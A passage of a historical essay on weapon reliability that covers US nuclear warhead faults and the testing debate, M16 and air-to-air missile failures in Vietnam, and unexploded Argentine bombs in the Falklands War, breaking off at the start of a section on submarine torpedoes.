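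In both cases the laboratory made a warhead safer but unintentionally made it much less reliable. Safety and reliability don't always conflict, since both replacement designs were safe and worked. The mistake was to treat a safety improvement as a minor change that didn't require a new test of the whole weapon.

### Livermore against Kidder

In 1987 several members of Congress wanted tighter limits on nuclear testing. They asked Livermore to let Ray Kidder, a senior physicist there, study whether the arsenal could stay reliable without tests. The laboratory agreed, but its director also had Miller and colleagues write a separate report. The two reports came out in the same month and reached opposite conclusions.

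Miller's group found that one-third of all warhead designs stockpiled since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem. The laboratories had believed each of these designs to be reliable and adequately tested when it entered service. Besides the W47 and W52, their examples include these:

| Warhead | What went wrong | How the laboratory found out |
|---|---|---|
| W45, for several small missiles | Half the expected yield after ageing | Nuclear test of an aged warhead |
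| B43 bomb | Half the expected yield after ageing | Nuclear test to see if its service life could be extended |
| W68, for the Poseidon missile | Its explosive was decomposing; the rebuilt version had a lower yield than expected | Routine inspection, then a nuclear test |
| W80, for a cruise missile | Almost no yield at low temperature | Nuclear test just before deployment |
| W84, for a cruise missile | Lower yield than expected | Nuclear test after a year in service |

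The ageing problem also affected five other designs, including one of the Minuteman's warheads. Extra missiles, even of different types, give little protection against a shared fault like this.

A warhead design usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to measure its reliability. Nine tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 28%. According to Hafemeister, in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* (2007), the agency in charge of American warheads starts from a reliability of 1.0 once a few tests have succeeded, and subtracts something for each defect it finds. An undiscovered fault therefore does not lower the rating, and the W47 would have been rated 1.0 until someone looked at the wire.

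Kidder's reply, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), examined 14 of the troubled designs and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the warheads then in service. Nine of the 14 cases dated from the 1960s, and Kidder blamed them on the rush to build weapons while testing was suspended. Mello's *No Serious Problems* (1995), a review for a group that favoured a test ban, gives the fullest account of the argument.

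The other five weapons came later, and in each Kidder found something the laboratories had not tested properly. For two, they had never tested the production version, which differed from the prototype. For two more, they had not tested the warhead after the kind of cold and rough handling it would meet on the way to its target. For the last, they had switched to an explosive they had never tested adequately. Two of the five weapons turned out to work anyway.

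Kidder also compared the yields designers had predicted with the measured yields and found that they agreed very closely. He argued that such close agreement would be impossible if small differences in materials and manufacture mattered much. The United States could therefore maintain its arsenal by inspecting warheads and rebuilding them exactly as before.

Miller and colleagues had two good answers. First tests of new devices tend to go well because designers give them generous margins. Unexpected results come later, when designers trim the device to fit a missile, add safety features or test it in extreme cold. They also doubted that anyone could rebuild a warhead exactly. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, some suppliers had gone out of business, and the lab's designers never found out why the new version had a lower yield.

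Both sides had reasons to favour their own conclusions. Miller ran Livermore's weapons programme, which depended on testing. Kidder was arguing against his own employer, which makes him more credible, but he had hoped for the answer he reached. In an earlier letter to a physics magazine, Kidder (1983) wrote that he did not know whether the arsenal's weapons were robust, but that they could and should be.

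Kidder and Miller's group disagreed much less about what had happened than about what to expect next. Kidder thought each failure had a specific cause that the laboratories could avoid in future. Miller's group emphasised that experts had been confident every time, and expected them to be wrong again. Kidder seems to have had the better case on the narrow question of whether a proven design needs more nuclear tests. Most of the worst surprises followed a change to the design, and inspection found others, including the faulty wire in the W47. But the ageing problem counts against his case, because nuclear tests revealed it in weapons that nobody had altered.

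The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and later evidence mostly favours Kidder. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded, from successes in finding and fixing problems over the previous ten years, that the country could maintain a reliable arsenal without nuclear explosions. Hafemeister reports that of 164 significant defects in 46 types of warhead, 112 reduced the estimated reliability by 1% or less and only nine by more than 10%. (The agency says it cannot put a number on the reliability lost to faults in the nuclear part itself, so these figures say little about failures like the W52's.)

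This evidence has a gap because nobody has detonated one of these warheads to check it since 1992. The weapons scientists Hopkins and Sharp argued in 2019 that the scientific basis for judging the arsenal was eroding. One of the replies in Issues' *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* grants that nuclear tests would increase confidence, but raises the question of how they would harm the country's security in other ways.

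### Selection without a war

Competition with the Soviet Union gave the United States a weaker reason to find hidden faults than one might expect, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. As long as both governments thought the W47 worked, it deterred an attack about as well as a warhead that did. Mello similarly argues that deterrence only requires an aggressor to think the weapons might explode. The fault would have harmed the United States only if the Soviets had learned of it or if war had come, and even then the country had thousands of other warheads.

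The rivalry gave both sides a strong reason to field weapons early. Seven new American designs entered service during the pause in testing, and half of the ten that followed by 1964 developed problems that needed nuclear tests. The race was only partly to blame, since the laboratories would probably have tested the W47 and W52 properly if testing had not paused. Without the race, though, they could have waited until testing resumed.

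The rivalry also made it risky to talk about faults. McNamara treated Goldwater's complaint as a danger to national security, which was a reasonable concern if the Soviets were listening. But an armed force that hides its failures from the enemy also hides them from most of the people who might demand repairs, as the American navy had done with its secret exploder.

The United States had no battles to learn from, so it needed other ways to find its mistakes. The low starting values in the war plan penalised unproven missiles. Technicians also took warheads apart every year, and by 2007 they were inspecting eleven of each type, according to Hafemeister. A sample of eleven would almost certainly reveal a fault present in half the warheads, but would miss one present in 5% of them more often than not.

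Competition within the United States may have helped too. The founding of Livermore in 1952 gave the country a second laboratory with nearly the same mission as Los Alamos, according to *Warhead politics*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Outsiders can learn about one laboratory's shortcomings by asking the other, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly. But according to the same article, Livermore once reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 and wrongly advised against building it. Despite the rivalry, each laboratory also fielded at least one warhead that didn't work.

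Safety faults did cause visible harm in peacetime. Hafemeister counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, 29 of which involved aircraft. Two of the aircraft accidents spread considerable radioactivity. The United States stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons on board. It set its modern safety criteria in 1968, but by 1990 only about half of its warheads had the strong and weak links.

Missiles improved much more clearly than warheads did, because the Air Force and Navy could keep firing them without their warheads. In 1964, about a quarter of the Minuteman missiles that left the ground failed in flight. The physicist Richard Feynman later estimated that about 4% of solid-fuelled rockets failed, and 2% of mature ones. The comparison is rough because not all of those rockets were weapons, but it suggests that a weapon can become reliable without a war if its owners can test nearly all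 of it repeatedly and are willing to count the failures.

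## American rifles and air-to-air missiles in Vietnam, 1965–1973

The United States fought in Vietnam with a new rifle and two air-to-air missiles that had done well in tests. In combat, the M16 often jammed, and about nine in ten missile shots failed to bring down an aircraft. Officials blamed soldiers for many of the jams, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had blamed submarine crews for the Mark 14 torpedo's failures. Soldiers and pilots also contributed to these failures, largely because their services had trained them badly.

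### Why the M16 jammed

The M16 is a light rifle that fires a small, fast bullet. Eugene Stoner of the Armalite company designed it in 1957, when the Army had already committed to a heavier rifle, the M14. The Army first planned to buy at most 85,000 M16s, mainly for airborne and special forces. When American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in 1965, their commanders asked for many more. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), there was no longer time to test the rifle thoroughly, and it became the basic infantry weapon with few improvements on the early versions.

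The early trials had been encouraging. The new rifle malfunctioned less often than the M14 in 1958 and only slightly more often in trials up to 1962, at about 14 malfunctions per 1,000 rounds compared with the M14's 12.

Then the Army changed the powder in the rifle's ammunition. The original Du Pont powder was made of short, hollow tubes, and the company could not mass-produce it to give the required bullet speed within the pressure limit. So in 1964 the Army approved a powder from Olin Mathieson with roughly spherical grains, called ball powder. The engineers who compared the powders did not measure how fast the rifle cycled with each.

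The type of powder mattered because an M16 uses gas from each shot to push back its bolt, which pulls out the empty case. A spring then drives the bolt forward with the next round. In tests with ball powder, the rifle cycled at up to about 960 rounds per minute, above its design limit of 850. At that speed the bolt could bounce as it closed, and the next round might not fire. By January 1966 the Army's Frankford Arsenal had fired 12,000 rounds from each of six rifles and confirmed that ball powder caused more malfunctions.

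From 1964 most of the rifle's ammunition contained Olin's ball powder, according to Time's *Defense Powder Pains*. Until the end of 1966, Colt, which made the rifles, used only Du Pont's type of powder in its factory tests, so the rifles were passing with different ammunition from what most soldiers would fire.

The worst malfunction was a failure to extract, in which the empty case stayed stuck in the chamber. A soldier often had to knock it out with a cleaning rod pushed down the barrel. The chamber had no chrome plating, so its steel rusted and pitted in the tropical damp, and a pitted chamber grips the case. Bartocci, a writer on firearms, considers the lack of plating the most serious cause of the jams. An inspection of the Marines' rifles supports this view, as it found about 65% unserviceable because of pitted chambers.

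The services had tested the M16 about 250 times, but only twice in a tropical environment, the only kind in which soldiers had used it in combat. Frankford Arsenal had warned in 1964 that the hardness of the brass cartridge cases affected some malfunctions, but the project manager saw no need to control the hardness.

### Cleaning, Congress and the repairs

In 1966, officials who surveyed the rifles in Vietnam blamed the malfunctions mainly on "inadequate cleaning, improper lubrication, and the continued use of worn parts", as quoted in AmmoLand's *Story Behind the M16 Comic Book Manual* (2019). Poor cleaning also accounted for about 78% of reported malfunctions in one set of training exercises in Louisiana, according to *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968). But those rifles had unplated chambers, so the figure doesn't show that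 the design was sound, and a rifle that needs so much cleaning is poorly suited to a jungle.

The Army had also made cleaning difficult. Many soldiers had no cleaning kits in 1966, and one brigade received its M16s only ten days before leaving for Vietnam. Early in 1968, the Army's review panel questioned over 2,000 soldiers there. About 24% had received no M16 training before they arrived, 28% had received none since arriving, and 23% were oiling their ammunition, which the instructions forbade. Cleaning supplies had reached Vietnam by then, but some units still ran short. Engineers were still considering whether to make space for a cleaning rod in the rifle's stock.

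Soldiers wrote to their parents about the jams, and according to an article on the history site Bunk, enough parents passed the letters to their congressmen to start an inquiry. A subcommittee led by Richard Ichord began work in May 1967. In October, the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) accused Army officials of conduct that bordered on criminal negligence.

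There were two main repairs. Colt designed a heavier buffer, the part behind the bolt that absorbs its recoil, which lowered the rifle's rate of fire. The new buffer entered production in December 1966, almost a year after the Frankford tests. In late 1966 a technical team recommended chrome-plating the chamber, and rifles with plated chambers appeared in September 1967. Both repairs were under way before the inquiry began, although pressure from Congress may have sped up the chrome plating.

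The Army approved the plated chamber without testing it. It had sent twelve plated rifles to Vietnam for a trial, but its technical team could find only two of them and learned nothing useful. The plating did reduce failures to extract.

Ball powder alone was not to blame for the M16's malfunctions. Either ball powder or Du Pont's type could work in a rifle that suited it, but the Army had changed the powder without adjusting the rifle. Bruno and colleagues found that an M16 with the new buffer and ball powder fired more rounds before its first malfunction than an M14 did, though fewer between later ones. With Du Pont's type of powder, an M16 with the new buffer was less reliable than either the M14 or the M16 using ball powder.

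They also compared how many rounds the M16 fired per malfunction in different settings:

| Source of the figures | Rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Factory endurance tests | 3,040 |
| Troop training | 2,293 |
| Factory acceptance tests | 1,922 |
| Trial in Panama, January 1968 | 296 |
| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 |

A soldier who fired 200 rounds would have had about a 10% chance of at least one malfunction at the acceptance-test rate, and a 49% chance at the Panama rate. (Some of the Panama malfunctions came from the less suitable powder, which the Army then stopped loading in ordinary rounds.)

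The figure from Southeast Asia is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean the rifle was at least four times as reliable in war as in the factory tests. Soldiers in combat clear jams without reporting them, so the reports probably missed most malfunctions. Marines in Vietnam also reported fewer malfunctions of every kind than testers did, except for failures to extract, which Marines were more likely to remember because they are hard to clear.

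### The AK-47, and whether jams changed a battle

Many of the Americans' opponents carried the AK-47, a Soviet design with a better reputation than the M16 for working when dirty. Its moving parts are heavy and fit loosely, so grit is less likely to stop them. The chamber is chrome-plated, and the cartridge tapers, which makes the empty case easier to pull out. But the AK-47 is heavier and less accurate than the M16, and its shorter cartridge has less range.

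The AK-47 probably deserved its reputation for reliability, but there is little evidence from direct comparisons. The Army tested it against the M14 and the M16 in 1962–63, but had too few AK-47s and too little ammunition for a full trial. American soldiers in Vietnam couldn't make the comparison either, because they had no way to count how often the enemy's rifles jammed.

There seems to be no good evidence that jams changed the result of any battle. In the spring of 1967, Marines fighting for the hills near Khe Sanh reported finding comrades who had died trying to clear their rifles, but the Marines still took the hills. American infantry could usually call on artillery and aircraft, so a battle seldom depended on rifles alone. Soldiers almost certainly died because their rifles jammed, and jams may have decided some firefights between small groups, where one man who can't shoot makes a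 large difference.

### From trigger to kill

American fighter crews had a similar problem with missiles. Their main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, was designed to shoot down bombers at long range. It had no built-in gun for the first part of the war, so its crews depended on missiles (Duddy, 2025, *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam*).

The Phantom carried two kinds of air-to-air missile, the Sparrow and the Sidewinder. The Sparrow steered toward the fighter's radar waves reflecting off the enemy aircraft, so the crew had to keep the radar on the target until the missile arrived. The Sidewinder followed the heat of the target's engine, so the pilot could turn away after firing. Its seeker produced a tone in the pilot's headset when it detected heat. Early Sidewinders had to be fired from behind the target, and they could steer toward the sun instead.

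In 1968 the Navy put Captain Frank Ault in charge of a review of its whole air-to-air missile system, from the factories to the cockpit. The Naval Air Systems Command published the results as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report. Between June 1965 and September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 missiles and scored about one kill for every ten firing attempts. Scarbro (2019), in *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness with More Missiles*, puts the number of engagements at nearly 360.

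Ault's team concentrated on the Sparrow, which had the worse results, and estimated how often each step of a shot succeeded. As with a torpedo, multiplying the chances for each step gives the chance that the whole shot succeeds.

| Step | Newly made missiles | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile launches and its motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
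| Crew makes no serious error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Every step succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so they can divide the fall from 57% to 13% among the steps. The share that belongs to the radar and missile is

$$\frac{\ln(0.72/0.34)}{\ln(0.57/0.13)} \approx 0.51$$

By the same method, crew errors account for about 25% of the fall, missiles that didn't launch properly for 18% and fuzes for 6%. So crews mattered a good deal, but equipment mattered about three times as much. (The division is rough. A missile that worked perfectly but couldn't follow a sharply turning fighter may have counted as faulty.)

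More than half of the fall, again on a logarithmic scale, had already happened in the fleet firings over American ranges, where there was no enemy. So a peacetime navy could have found most of the problem by having ordinary squadrons regularly fire missiles from its stocks.

### What went wrong with the shots

In combat, a quarter of the Sparrows misfired. Ault's team attributed most of these misfires to the launcher, because engineers had adapted a missile designed to slide off a rail so that it dropped from under the aircraft first. The radar system also failed often, running for an average of only five to ten hours between failures on the newer Phantoms. Its built-in test equipment was supposed to locate faults, but in one study it correctly identified the part to remove only 18% of the time.

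Some missiles were damaged before anyone fired them. Carrier aircraft repeatedly took off and landed with the same missiles, and each flight shook the electronics. Ships lacked adequate equipment for loading Sparrows, poor containers let parts deteriorate in transit, and the loading crews also handled bombs. Ault's team wrote that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs", but did not estimate how many shots failed because of this damage. Replacing a defective Sparrow took 270 to 296 days, because the Navy had to send it back to the United States for repair.

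Many of the crew errors were shots fired from outside the zone around the target from which the missile could hit. This zone changes with height, speed and direction. The Phantom's computer calculated it for a large bomber flying straight at high altitude, so against a small fighter turning near the ground, the pilot had to judge it by eye. When experienced Navy pilots flew mock combat over an instrumented range, about half of their simulated shots were from outside the zone.

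The Sparrow was also slow to fire. The radar and missile needed 3.8 seconds to get ready, and another 1.4 seconds passed between the pull of the trigger and the launch. An enemy turn in that time could ruin a good shot.

The Sidewinder was simpler. It did not need the aircraft's radar, and a mechanic could check its seeker with a flashlight. It also got better results, as one would expect from a weapon with fewer steps that could fail.

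### Why the tests misled

Operational tests before the war had predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71% of the time and the Sidewinder 65%. In combat up to the bombing halt of 1968, about 330 Sparrows produced 27 kills, or 8%, and the first Sidewinder model in use, the AIM-9B, had a success rate of about 15% (Angevine, *Adapting to Disruption*, 2020).

Almost all the test targets were drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and many carried devices that strengthened their radar reflections. Technicians had maintained the test missiles carefully. When a shot failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design, even though missiles would also be poorly maintained on a busy aircraft carrier. Excusing failures was probably the worst of these three practices, because a military can correct for easy conditions if it knows about them, but a test can't reveal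 a weapon's faults if the testers explain away every failure.

The testers chose high, steady targets because both services expected to fight Soviet bombers, and the tests may have been reasonable for that war. But North Vietnam flew small Soviet-built MiG fighters, which turned hard at low altitude or made one fast pass from behind and left.

Ault's team also blamed the Navy's way of buying missiles. Under a fixed-price contract, a manufacturer had little reason to pay for more quality than the inspector demanded, and the Navy had set quality "goals" when it should have set requirements. Years of work on the Sparrow had gone into improving its performance, but its overall reliability had stayed about the same. One company made all the Sparrows, and the team wanted a second supplier, partly because it expected competition to raise quality.

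The Navy had learned of many of these faults before. Several earlier reviews had made the same recommendations. There were nine different forms for reporting a missile malfunction, and what happened to a complaint often depended on which form was used.

### The Navy and the Air Force respond

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam at the end of October 1968 and did not resume a major campaign until 1972, so both services had more than three years to improve.

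Ault's team found just over 200 problems. It recommended that the Navy stop adding features to its missiles and concentrate on reliability, and that a Phantom count as ready only if its missile radar worked. It wanted every fighter to fire at least one missile a year, because squadrons had gone to sea with aircraft that had never fired one. It also wanted each Phantom pilot in the fleet to fire four a year. About two-thirds of the estimated initial cost of $62.5 million was for aircrews and performance in the air, including new practice ranges.

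One recommendation was an advanced school for fighter pilots. The Navy quickly set up Topgun at Miramar in California, and its first class graduated in April 1969. Instructors with combat experience flew small aircraft that performed like MiGs rather than like the students' own Phantoms. They also taught students to avoid the Sparrow and use the Sidewinder. By mid-1972 more than 200 aviators had passed through the school and returned to the fleet, where they taught others.

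The Navy also kept improving its Sidewinder. It introduced a cooled seeker in 1966, which could detect fainter heat, and by 1972 it had a better version of the missile, the AIM-9G.

The Air Force mostly looked for technical solutions. In the spring of 1967 it began hanging gun pods under its Phantoms, and crews scored four kills the first eight times they fired them. A new model, the F-4E, had a built-in gun, but only 72 had reached Southeast Asia by mid-1971. In 1972 the Air Force opened a control centre called Teaball, which combined radar with intercepted enemy radio messages to warn pilots of approaching MiGs.

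The Air Force's missile changes went badly. It revived its own heat-seeking missile, the Falcon, and wired its newest Phantoms so that they could not carry Sidewinders. The Falcon stored its coolant inside the missile, so a pilot had to fire within two minutes of arming it. Commanders gave up on it in less than three months and had the aircraft rewired for the old Sidewinder. Angevine attributes the choice of the Falcon partly to the Sidewinder's origins in the Navy. When the Air Force later asked for the AIM-9G, a newer Navy Sidewinder, the missile did not fit Air Force launchers.

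Air Force training changed little until the war was nearly over. For years the standard six-month programme had included over 100 ground-attack missions and only six for air combat. Commanders restricted manoeuvres because accidents had been so common. The Air Force had lost 824 aircraft in 1951, and stricter safety rules had helped cut annual losses to 262 by 1965. The rules probably saved many pilots in peacetime, but they also left pilots less prepared for combat.

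The Air Force also avoided sending any pilot on a second tour until every pilot had served one. This was fair, but it replaced experienced pilots with beginners. Its fighter pilots in the war averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft in 1965, but those facing MiGs averaged 240 by June 1968.

### Reliability or training?

From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft shot down 118 MiGs and lost 55 aircraft to them, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Both the Air Force and the Navy were doing worse toward the end of that period. When the air war resumed, the two services had very different results.

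| Service | MiGs shot down and aircraft lost before the halt | MiGs shot down and aircraft lost, January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 and 6, or 1.5 to 1 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 24 and 2, or 12 to 1 |
| Air Force | 27 and 24, or 1.1 to 1 (October 1967 to March 1968) | 48 and 24, or 2 to 1 |

These are Angevine's figures, and they don't all agree. He also credits all American forces together with only 24 MiGs from July 1967 to March 1968, so the Air Force's 27 may be too high. (Scarbro puts the Navy's later ratio as high as 15 to 1.)

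The Navy's 12 to 1 ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only two losses. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Even so, the Navy probably fought better than the Air Force in 1972. If the services had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap this large in the Navy's favour less than 1% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the Navy had a better missile. Its AIM-9G scored 23 kills in 50 shots, or 46%. The Air Force's newest Sidewinder, the AIM-9J, scored 4 in 31 attempts, or 13%. The samples are small, but their 95% confidence intervals, 32% to 61% and 4% to 30%, do not overlap.

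If the Navy's 50 Sidewinders had done only as well as the AIM-9J, they would have scored six or seven kills. With the Navy's one other kill, its ratio would have been nearly 4 to 1, still better than the Air Force's 2 to 1. By this rough estimate, the difference between the missiles could explain most of the Navy's advantage, but the estimate gives the missile too much credit. The Navy's 46% success rate also depended on its pilots, since a well-trained pilot takes fewer shots from outside the missile's limits.

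Training also let the Navy work around the Sparrow's faults, which it couldn't repair. After the air war resumed, about two-thirds of the Sparrows fired by both services malfunctioned. Navy pilots scored 23 of their 24 kills with Sidewinders, while the Air Force still scored 30 of its 48 with Sparrows. The crew of the *Ark Royal* had done much the same as the Navy in 1941, when they changed to an exploder that worked.

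Duddy writes that changes to missile design during the war did not significantly improve results. This is true of the Sparrow, whose "dogfight" version scored 34 kills in 281 shots (12%), but not of the Navy's Sidewinder.

In postwar interviews, Air Force crews gave training as the main reason for the Navy's success. This is fairly good evidence, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the Navy. Some Navy pilots returning from combat said that fighting MiGs was like Topgun against weaker opponents. But the Navy also had ships in the Gulf of Tonkin that watched the coast with good radar, and their controllers had trained closely with the pilots. The Air Force's kill ratio improved to almost 4 to 1 after its Teaball warning center opened, and at least half of the six aircraft it then lost to MiGs went down while Teaball was not working. Timely warning may have mattered almost as much as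 training.

Better missiles would have changed many engagements before 1968. If the almost 600 missiles fired had done as well as the AIM-9G later did, they would have shot down about 270 aircraft, enough to cripple North Vietnam's small air force. North Vietnam would surely have stopped sending up its MiGs long before losing that many. This would have made bombing easier for the Americans, but guns and surface-to-air missiles shot down most of the aircraft they lost over North Vietnam, so they would still have lost many.

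## Unexploded bombs and faulty torpedoes in the Falklands War, 1982

Duds may have come closer to deciding the Falklands War than any other war since 1939. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory about 400 miles off its coast, on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake them, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Argentine aircraft hit British ships with about 13 bombs that did not explode.

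American missiles had done badly in Vietnam partly because targets behaved differently from those in tests. The Argentine bombs also failed in conditions that did not suit them, but this time the British had largely created those conditions.

### Thirteen bombs in eight ships

The official British account, the Ministry of Defence's *The Falklands Campaign* (1982), does not say how many duds hit the fleet. The usual count is this:

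| Date | Ship | Duds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | *Glasgow*, destroyer | 1 | Passed through the hull; repairs took days |
| 21 May | *Antrim*, destroyer | 1 | Stopped in a lavatory |
| 21 May | *Argonaut*, frigate | 2 | Lodged in the boiler room and a missile magazine |
| 23 May | *Antelope*, frigate | 2 | One exploded during disposal, and the ship sank |
| 24 May | *Sir Galahad*, landing ship | 1 | Removed; a later attack destroyed the ship |
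| 24 May | *Sir Lancelot*, landing ship | 1 | Removed |
| 25 May | *Broadsword*, frigate | 1 | Bounced off the sea and up through the flight deck |
| 8 June | *Plymouth*, frigate | 4 | One set off a depth charge, which started a fire |

Other counts are possible because the table leaves out near misses and bombs that only glanced off a ship. The History Herald's *Falklands War*, for example, mentions two more duds that a Skyhawk jet dropped in an attack on the frigate *Ardent* on 21 May. Later attacks that day sank *Ardent*.

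The bomb in *Antrim* was a British-made 1,000-pounder. According to an eyewitness account from Emsworth Museum, it entered from astern, went through an empty magazine, bulged the flight deck from below and stopped in a toilet cubicle.

These duds still did considerable harm. *The Forgotten Few of the Falklands*, an article about the navy's bomb disposal divers, describes how army engineers removed the fuze from the bomb in *Argonaut*'s boiler room on 23 May. The same team then tried to defuse *Antelope*'s bombs, but one exploded, killing Staff Sergeant James Prescott. Teams were still removing bombs from three ships on 26 May, according to the Royal Naval Association's *26 May unexploded bombs tackled by divers*. Nobody had planned for this work, and Vernon Link, a naval heritage site, reports that it severely affected the readiness of the escorts and landing ships.

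(A missile that fails to explode may even sink a ship. *Falkland war and the loss of British ships sparks a renewed interest* states that the warhead of the Exocet missile that hit the destroyer *Sheffield* on 4 May did not go off, and that fire destroyed the ship. Accounts disagree about the warhead.)

### Why the bombs did not arm

A bomb should not be able to explode while it is close to the aircraft that carries it. On a typical fuze, a small propeller spins in the wind as the bomb falls, and the fuze arms only after a set number of turns. If the bomb lands before then, it is a dud. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped in level flight from height $h$ falls for

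$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The Ministry of Defence writes that aircraft usually attacked the landing area from below 100 feet, which gives a bomb at most 2.5 seconds. A fuze that took three seconds to arm would have needed a drop from about 145 feet. (The three seconds are only an example.)

Setting the fuze to arm sooner would have endangered the pilot. A falling bomb keeps the forward speed of the aircraft, so the aircraft is almost directly overhead when the bomb hits the ship. If the aircraft is flying at 100 feet, the explosion of a 1,000-pound bomb could easily destroy both it and the ship. Another delay, between impact and explosion, gives the pilot time to get away, but the bomb may pass out through the far side of a thin hull before it explodes.

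The pilots flew low because of the British defences. The fleet's Sea Dart missile was dangerous to aircraft at medium and high altitude, which Argentina knew because it had bought two British destroyers armed with it. According to the Ministry of Defence, Sea Dart forced the attackers down to heights where other weapons could hit them more easily, and this "often prevented their bombs from fuzing". The ministry lists 72 aircraft as confirmed kills and credits Sea Dart with only 8 of them. This count understates the missile's value because Sea Dart also protected ships from pilots who stayed out of its reach.

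The British chose to land at San Carlos Water, an inlet among low hills that sheltered the ships from Exocets. Argentine pilots came over the hills with only seconds to find a target and aim.

The bombs' reliability depended on the height from which they were dropped, so testers could not have measured a single rate in advance. The bombs might have worked nearly every time from 500 feet and seldom from 50, and the British strongly influenced how low the Argentine pilots flew. Jamming can likewise let an enemy reduce the reliability of a modern guided weapon.

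Flying low may have been the right choice even with so many duds. Suppose, using invented figures, that of 100 pilots who attack at very low level, 10 are shot down and 30 hit a ship with a bomb that explodes. If they climb before releasing, 40 are shot down but 90 score such a hit. Low attacks then achieve 3 explosions per aircraft lost, and higher attacks 2.25. But the higher attacks cause three times as many explosions in total, which might matter more to a country that has to stop a landing within a few days.

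### The repair and the quarrel with the BBC

Argentina did not need a new fuze, because a bomb with fins or a parachute that open behind it slows down after release, so it takes longer to reach the ship and the aircraft has time to get clear. The Argentine navy already had American bombs of this kind, and its Skyhawks used them against *Ardent* on 21 May. But the air force, which flew most of the attacks on the ships, mainly used ordinary bombs. It had never fought a foreign enemy before 1 May 1982, so it had no earlier battles to learn from (Poggio, *Why Didn't the Bombs Explode?*, 2024).

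It was also hard for Argentina to see the fault. Pilots were out of sight within seconds of dropping a bomb, and the best evidence was inside British ships, whose crews had reason to keep quiet about it. Argentina had no accident like the one in 1941, when the British attacked one of their own cruisers and learned within hours that their magnetic exploders were faulty.

While the fighting continued, British news reports disclosed that many of the bombs were not exploding. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, later blamed the BBC World Service for helping Argentina to correct the fault. The BBC seems to have got the information from a Ministry of Defence briefing, in which case the ministry deserves at least part of the blame. In its own account, the ministry admits to "considerable controversy" over what military information the press could publish, but doesn't mention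 the bombs in that connection.

Argentina did adapt, and by 8 June its air force was using improvised devices to slow its bombs. That day its aircraft wrecked the landing ships *Sir Galahad* and *Sir Tristram* at Fitzroy, killing 50 men. It is much less clear that the news reports prompted the change, since Argentine officers could have worked out the problem from their pilots' reports and the number of ships still afloat. The fix was also incomplete, as all four bombs that hit *Plymouth* the same day failed to explode.

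### Would the landing have failed?

Bombs exploded inside five British ships during the war: *Ardent*, *Antelope*, the destroyer *Coventry*, *Sir Galahad* and *Sir Tristram*. All but *Sir Tristram* were lost. With four losses out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true loss rate is 28% to 99%.

Seven of the ships in the table survived the attack in which duds hit them. If those bombs had exploded, the same range of loss rates implies that two to seven of the ships would have been lost. Four or five is a reasonable guess, slightly below the 80% rate because *Ardent* and *Coventry* each took several bombs, while most of the seven took only one. One of the seven, *Sir Galahad*, was lost later anyway.

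Britain sent 23 destroyers and frigates to the South Atlantic and lost four. If the bombs had worked, it would in the worst case have lost nine, eight of them by 25 May, when some of the 23 had not yet arrived. *Ardent* was one of seven escorts protecting the landing on 21 May and sank that day. Working bombs would probably have sunk *Antrim* or *Argonaut* too, and possibly both. *Broadsword* rescued many of *Coventry*'s crew on 25 May, so many more sailors would have died if both ships had sunk.

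A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard (1983), thought that warnings of disaster had failed to come true only because some bombs did not explode. The speaker was criticising the decision to do without large aircraft carriers, and so had a reason to stress how close the fleet had come to disaster. Still, the argument had merit. The fleet had landed an army without control of the air, and the anchorage often held up to eight troop or supply ships at once. With fewer escorts, Argentine pilots would have found it easier to reach those ships, which carried stores the troops depended on.

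Several things suggest the landing would have survived. About 5,000 men were ashore before the first air attacks at midday on 21 May. The two carriers, whose loss would have been much more serious, stayed far to the east, and none of the 13 bombs came near them. Argentina was also running short of aircraft and pilots. The Ministry of Defence counted 51 aircraft destroyed between 21 and 25 May. Later counts put the figure at about 22, which was still a heavy loss for a force that had started with roughly 100 suitable aircraft. After 25 May, attacks on the landing area became much less frequent.

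If the British had lost three escorts on the first day, they would also have changed their tactics. They might have unloaded only at night, or risked moving the carriers closer to give the Sea Harrier fighters more time over the islands. The government might also have lost the will to continue, though this is the hardest part of the counterfactual to judge.

If Argentina's bombs had worked, Britain would probably still have won, but it would have suffered heavier losses and faced a real chance of defeat. It is fair to imagine Argentina with working bombs, because bombs that could explode after a low drop already existed and its own navy had some.

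### Why *Conqueror* used an old torpedo

Submariners on both sides in 1982 would have known about the torpedo failures of the Second World War. On 2 May, the British nuclear submarine *Conqueror* prepared to attack the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. It carried Britain's new torpedo, the Mark 24 Tigerfish, which the submarine could steer through a trailing wire, and the old Mark 8, which had entered service in 1927 and ran in a straight line.

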